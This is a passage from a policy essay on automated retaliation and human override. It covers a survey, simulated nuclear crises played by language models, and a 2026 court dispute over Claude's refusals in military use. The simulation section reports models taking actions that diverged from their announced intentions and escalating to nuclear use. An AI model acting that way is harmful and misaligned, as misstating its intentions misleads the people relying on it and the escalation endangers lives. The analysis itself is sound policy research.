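A survey can't recreate the fear, the secret intelligence or the advice to ministers in a real crisis. Participants couldn't negotiate, make a counter-threat or try to disable the system. They also knew the system was on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or could still turn it off. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this uncertainty could weaken the threat. Their study removed this uncertainty, but automation still didn't make the threat more credible to the group closest to actual decisions.

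### Language models in simulated crises

The system in the survey followed one fixed rule. A language model might instead have authority to choose its response, and its threats would then be useful only if rivals could predict whether it would carry them out.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. All three models have since been superseded. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose what to do. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini half the time.

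Claude became less predictable as the stakes rose. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels of escalation. But 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its most extreme ones went further than it had announced. A rival who took its announcements literally would therefore often have underestimated the danger. Because these are percentages of the actions Claude took, they don't measure how often it followed through on its gravest threats.

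GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it announced a serious escalation on turn 18 but then did something much milder. Gemini predicted a conventional attack next, based on GPT-5.2's habit of not following through. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned it into all-out war.

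The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change, and there were only 21 games. No one ordered the models to carry out a fixed threat, either. But the games suggest that a model left to use its own judgement would make a poor commitment device, because rivals could study its past behaviour and still mispredict what it would do at a crucial moment.

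### Promises to keep people in control

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that their results could tempt states to automate, and they suggest international agreements to prevent it. They note that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command, but they do not list Russia, the country in the survey. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a joint step toward such limits in November 2024.

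Governments can drop a policy like this, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they were following it. But to frighten a rival with an automatic system, a state would have to reveal it and openly break its promise. Such promises protect less against a state that automates for speed, because it doesn't need to tell anyone about the system.

States also differ in how much they lose by promising human control. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike loses little, while one that wants to use nuclear threats to seize territory loses more, because the promise confirms that a person could still back down.

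### Conventional and cyber retaliation

Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might make conventional threats more credible too, but they leave this for future research. The benefit is probably smaller than for nuclear threats. A state can often answer a border raid with an air strike without risking its own destruction, so rivals have less reason to doubt that its leaders would order one. An air strike is also a milder punishment, so a rival must think it much more likely before calling off the raid. A rival can also use minor attacks to learn what triggers an automatic response, then keep later attacks just below that level.

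If both sides automate, each response can trigger a larger one, as happened with the two booksellers' programs on Amazon. Suppose each program answers a strike with one a quarter larger. The tenth reply would be more than nine times the size of the first strike. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Share prices recovered, but deaths from an exchange of air strikes could not be reversed.

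Cyber retaliation is also difficult because the victim may not know who attacked. Hackers can work through computers in other countries, so a third state could trick an automatic system into hitting the wrong target. States also have trouble showing rivals that the threat is real. A cyber weapon often relies on a flaw that its target hasn't noticed and can fix once it learns about it. A state could announce that it will always retaliate, but proving that it has the means might reveal the flaw and make the weapon useless.

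An automatic system is a target for hackers. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which many players who had a way to attack an opponent's nuclear command system used it. Revealing how an automatic system works makes it easier to attack. Thompson gives this as one reason the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, because the Americans would have had a better chance of disabling or tricking it if they had known about it.

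## Human override and the pressure to remove it

If a rival might trick or hack an automatic system, its owner will want a way to stop it. But a rival who knows that a person can cancel the system's response may attack anyway, expecting that person to back down. On this argument, an automated threat with a human override is no more credible than the human, so an owner who wants commitment should remove the override.

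The argument is right that an override weakens a threat. It doesn't follow that the threat stops working.

### How much an override weakens a threat

A threat of automatic retaliation can deter an attack even if officials would probably cancel the retaliation. In an example with invented numbers, B is considering attacking A, whose system retaliates unless an official cancels it. B gains 10 if A doesn't retaliate and loses 90 if it does. If the chance of retaliation is p, B expects 10(1 − p) − 90p from attacking, which is negative when p is above 10%. A's officials could therefore cancel almost 90% of the time and B would still do better not to attack. In general, if B gains G when A doesn't retaliate and loses L when it does, the threat deters B when the chance of retaliation is above G/(G + L).

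If B lost only 5 from retaliation, the threshold would be two thirds, and the threat would fail if officials cancelled retaliation more than one time in three.

Removing people therefore adds the least deterrence where the punishment is worst, as long as they would cancel equally often however severe the punishment. But they might cancel severe punishments more often, because an official has more reason to cancel a response that will bring a terrible counterattack. In the earlier nuclear example, A would lose 100 by retaliating and 10 by accepting the loss of an ally, so a leader who thinks only about consequences would always cancel. The probability of punishment would then be zero, and B would not be deterred however severe the punishment was.

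But B would have to be almost certain that the leader would cancel retaliation. If B would lose 990 from retaliation, attacking would leave it worse off on average if there were more than a 1% chance that anger, confusion or principle would keep the leader from cancelling. The MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at nearly 40% whether or not a person kept the final decision.

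B also has to believe that the override is gone. A can show B a program with no cancel command, but can't easily show that nobody can cut the power. Leskelä points out that the other side often has to make some effort to check a commitment, and that the target of a threat may not want to. Very simple mechanisms are an exception because outsiders can easily see how they work. But they are inflexible, so their designers have to know in advance exactly which events should trigger them.

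### What false alarms add

Suppose, again for illustration, that A's system has a 1% chance each year of retaliating against an attack that never happened, and that A would lose 1,000 if it did. Without an override, A's expected loss is 10 a year. If people can override the system and catch nine false alarms in ten, the expected loss falls to 1. Removing the override raises A's expected loss by 9 a year, so it is worthwhile only if the extra credibility is worth more than that.

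If B would lose 90 from retaliation and officials would cancel it half the time, the threat already works with the override in place, so A would lose 9 a year by removing it and gain nothing. If B would lose only 5, removing the override turns a threat that fails into one that works, which could be worth a lot to A. But A is unlikely to lose 1,000 when retaliation that mild happens by mistake. If A lost 20, the override would save it only 0.18 a year.

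The case for removing human override is strongest for small, frequent punishments, such as matching a competitor's price cut, which shops already let software do.

The most doubtful assumption here is that people catch nine in ten false alarms. In 2003, the American operators of a missile defence system had a minute to stop it from shooting down a British plane and didn't. If people catch only one false alarm in ten, A's expected loss is 9 a year and the override saves 1. An override that nobody has time to use also doesn't help a leader back down, so it makes little difference to the threat.

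### One switch with two uses

A leader can use the override switch to stop a mistaken launch or to avoid carrying out a threat after a real attack. Only the second use weakens the commitment, but the system can't detect which one the leader intends.

One way to separate them is to give the switch to officers who judge only whether an attack has happened, not whether retaliating is wise. If they mistook one real attack in ten for a false alarm, retaliation would still be 90% likely, which is enough to deter B whether it stands to lose 90 or 5. This works only if the leader cannot phone the officers and tell them what to find. B would also have a new reason to make a real attack look like a malfunction.

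A could instead make the system wait for proof of nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did. This would rule out many false alarms without giving anyone a chance to relent. A state can wait only if its weapons and communications can survive the first strike.

Another approach is to impose a penalty for using the override, as in Lohmann's model, where a government can overrule its central bank but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. In the nuclear example, cancelling a mistaken launch would save A 100, while backing down after a real attack would save 90. A penalty of 95 would therefore lead A to cancel a mistaken launch but still retaliate after a real attack. Nobody could set the penalty that precisely. Less precision is needed when carrying out a threat would do the side that made it little harm if justified but great harm if mistaken. One example might be a threat of trade sanctions against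 an ally that could turn out to be innocent.

A penalty for cancelling could work even if the decision takes only minutes, because it can be imposed afterwards. An official who cancelled might automatically lose their post unless an inquiry found that the alarm was false. McCallum's objection to contracts for central bankers also applies, because a government that welcomed the cancellation might not want to enforce the penalty.

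### Developers who can change the model

Someone other than the owner of an AI system may also be able to stop it from acting. Many organisations use models that another company trains, and that company influences what the models will refuse to do. In 2026 this led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass spying on Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused them in February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

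The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

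The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow. On that reading, a supplier's motives are irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

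Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it could neither see what a model was doing nor shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. If so, Anthropic had no override in the strict sense, because it couldn't stop a particular decision. The court's majority replied that Anthropic's training shapes every new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing, saying everyone knew the Pentagon would need a different model within three months.

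A developer therefore has two main forms of influence, trained refusals and updates, and they affect commitment differently. A refusal trained into a model is part of the delegate, and the principal can test for it before relying on the model. An update is more like an owner rewriting a program, except that the developer makes the change rather than the principal. A rival facing a threat that relies on an outside developer's model has to consider both whether the current version will refuse to carry it out and whether the next version will.

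Trained refusals can strengthen a commitment to restraint. A model that reliably refused to fire without human approval would help a state show that it had kept people in charge.

The idea of a developer holding a literal override came up only in a disputed conversation. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would stop Claude from helping to shoot down missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that all its proposed contracts had allowed missile defence. If a supplier did have to approve such a response,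 an attacker could hope for a refusal from one more person.

A buyer could reduce a developer's influence by keeping one version of a model on its own computers and never updating it, but the model would soon be out of date. The buyer could also choose a supplier that sets fewer conditions. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The ruling may therefore leave fewer companies willing to refuse.

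The ruling may still be overturned. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August a federal judge in California had already set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, made under a narrower law. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim", and Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge found unlawful retaliation.

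### Why people actually remove the human

The Pentagon's public arguments in this dispute were about speed and reliability. On a podcast summarised in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator might not be able to pick out by eye. He also mentioned lasers that would shoot down drones while soldiers slept, and the need to keep up with China in autonomous drones and underwater vehicles.

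An interceptor's main value isn't commitment, because it would be worth having even if the enemy didn't know it existed. Michael also objected to negotiating exceptions one at a time, because he couldn't predict how the military would use AI over the next 20 years. He wanted more options, which is almost the opposite of a commitment motive, since a principal commits by giving options up.

Oleg Belyakov's internal Soviet paper of 1985 is the clearest document on the other side. The plan for the automatic system it supported included notifying the adversary, which would make little sense unless the planners expected the system to deter. Lowther and McGiffin's American proposal was mainly about speed.

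Companies also tend to cite speed, scale and lower costs. Amazon's alleged policy of never being the first to cut a price comes closer to a commitment motive, because the executive who described it reportedly expected prices to rise. But that was a reason to have a rigid rule, which could have worked even if employees could still suspend it.

For governments, the shortage of such documents is fairly strong evidence that commitment is seldom the main motive. A commitment works only if rivals know about it, so a government that removed its override to deter them would have good reason to say so publicly. But companies have a reason to keep quiet, because an executive who wrote that a rigid program would push up competitors' prices would be creating evidence for a competition regulator.

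Businesses probably take people out of routine decisions most often to save money, because checking every price by hand would defeat the purpose of the software. But a firm that automates for this reason usually keeps the power to step in, and a large competitor can guess that it does. The wish to avoid blame could lead people either to remove human override or to keep it. The experiments on delegation suggest that people like to let someone else make an embarrassing choice, but a leader who fears a scandal may want an official who can override the system and take responsibility for a mistake.

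A principal can therefore commit itself without intending to. If a military automates because it has only 90 seconds to act, its officers may lose any practical chance to cancel, and an enemy may notice this. The threat becomes more credible, but the military also suffers the consequences of false alarms that those officers no longer catch.

### What oversight rules cover

Most rules on human oversight aim to prevent errors and abuse. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can disregard or reverse their output and halt them with a stop button or something similar. The people overseeing these systems must also be able to recognise their own tendency to trust them too much.

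A company that followed this rule couldn't remove the override to influence a rival. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses leaves out ordinary retail pricing and purchasing. The Act therefore misses most of the situations in which removing an override might change a rival's behaviour.

American military policy is looser. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement when deciding to switch a weapon on, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.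 Michael said the military was working on procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk.

The stated policy is stricter for nuclear weapons. A senior defence official said in February 2026 that a human remains in the loop on every decision to use them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, replied that it also matters how much AI influences that human. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends satisfies the policy but won't catch many false alarms.

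### Could mutual limits remove the incentive?

A state that removes its human override also puts its rival at risk, because a mistaken launch would hurt both. Suppose A and B each have an automatic system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, and a mistaken launch by either lowers each state's payoff by 1,000. With an override, people would catch nine in ten false alarms. Removing it makes a state more credible, which adds 12 a year to that state's payoff. The table shows the average yearly payoffs, with A's first.

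| | B keeps its override | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its override | −2, −2 | −11, 1 |
| A removes it | 1, −11 | −8, −8 |

Each state does better by removing its override, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between owners who pay their managers for revenue. It arises here when the extra credibility is worth between 9 and 18 a year. Below 9, neither state wants to remove its override. Above 18, both would rather remove their overrides than accept a ban on removal, though that assumes each commitment keeps its full value when the other side has one too. That assumption failed in the bridge example, where two programs that would not yield caused a crash.

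An agreement to keep overrides could therefore help both states, but each would still be tempted to break it. Since a secret breach wouldn't deter anyone, the greater danger is that a state would announce during a crisis that it had just switched its override off. The software might take only minutes to change, so inspections from the year before would offer little assurance. Leskelä suggests that promises to cooperate are easier to verify than threats because both sides want the checks to succeed. States could use that shared interest to agree on hardware that is slower to change, such as a physical lock that takes days to remove.

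An agreement of this kind does less to restrain a state that automates for speed, because that state can gain by cheating in secret. Limits on the weapons that make the state fear losing its forces within minutes may work better. If both sides kept missiles away from each other's borders, each would have more time to check an alarm. Inspectors can also count missile launchers more easily than they can find a hidden line of code.
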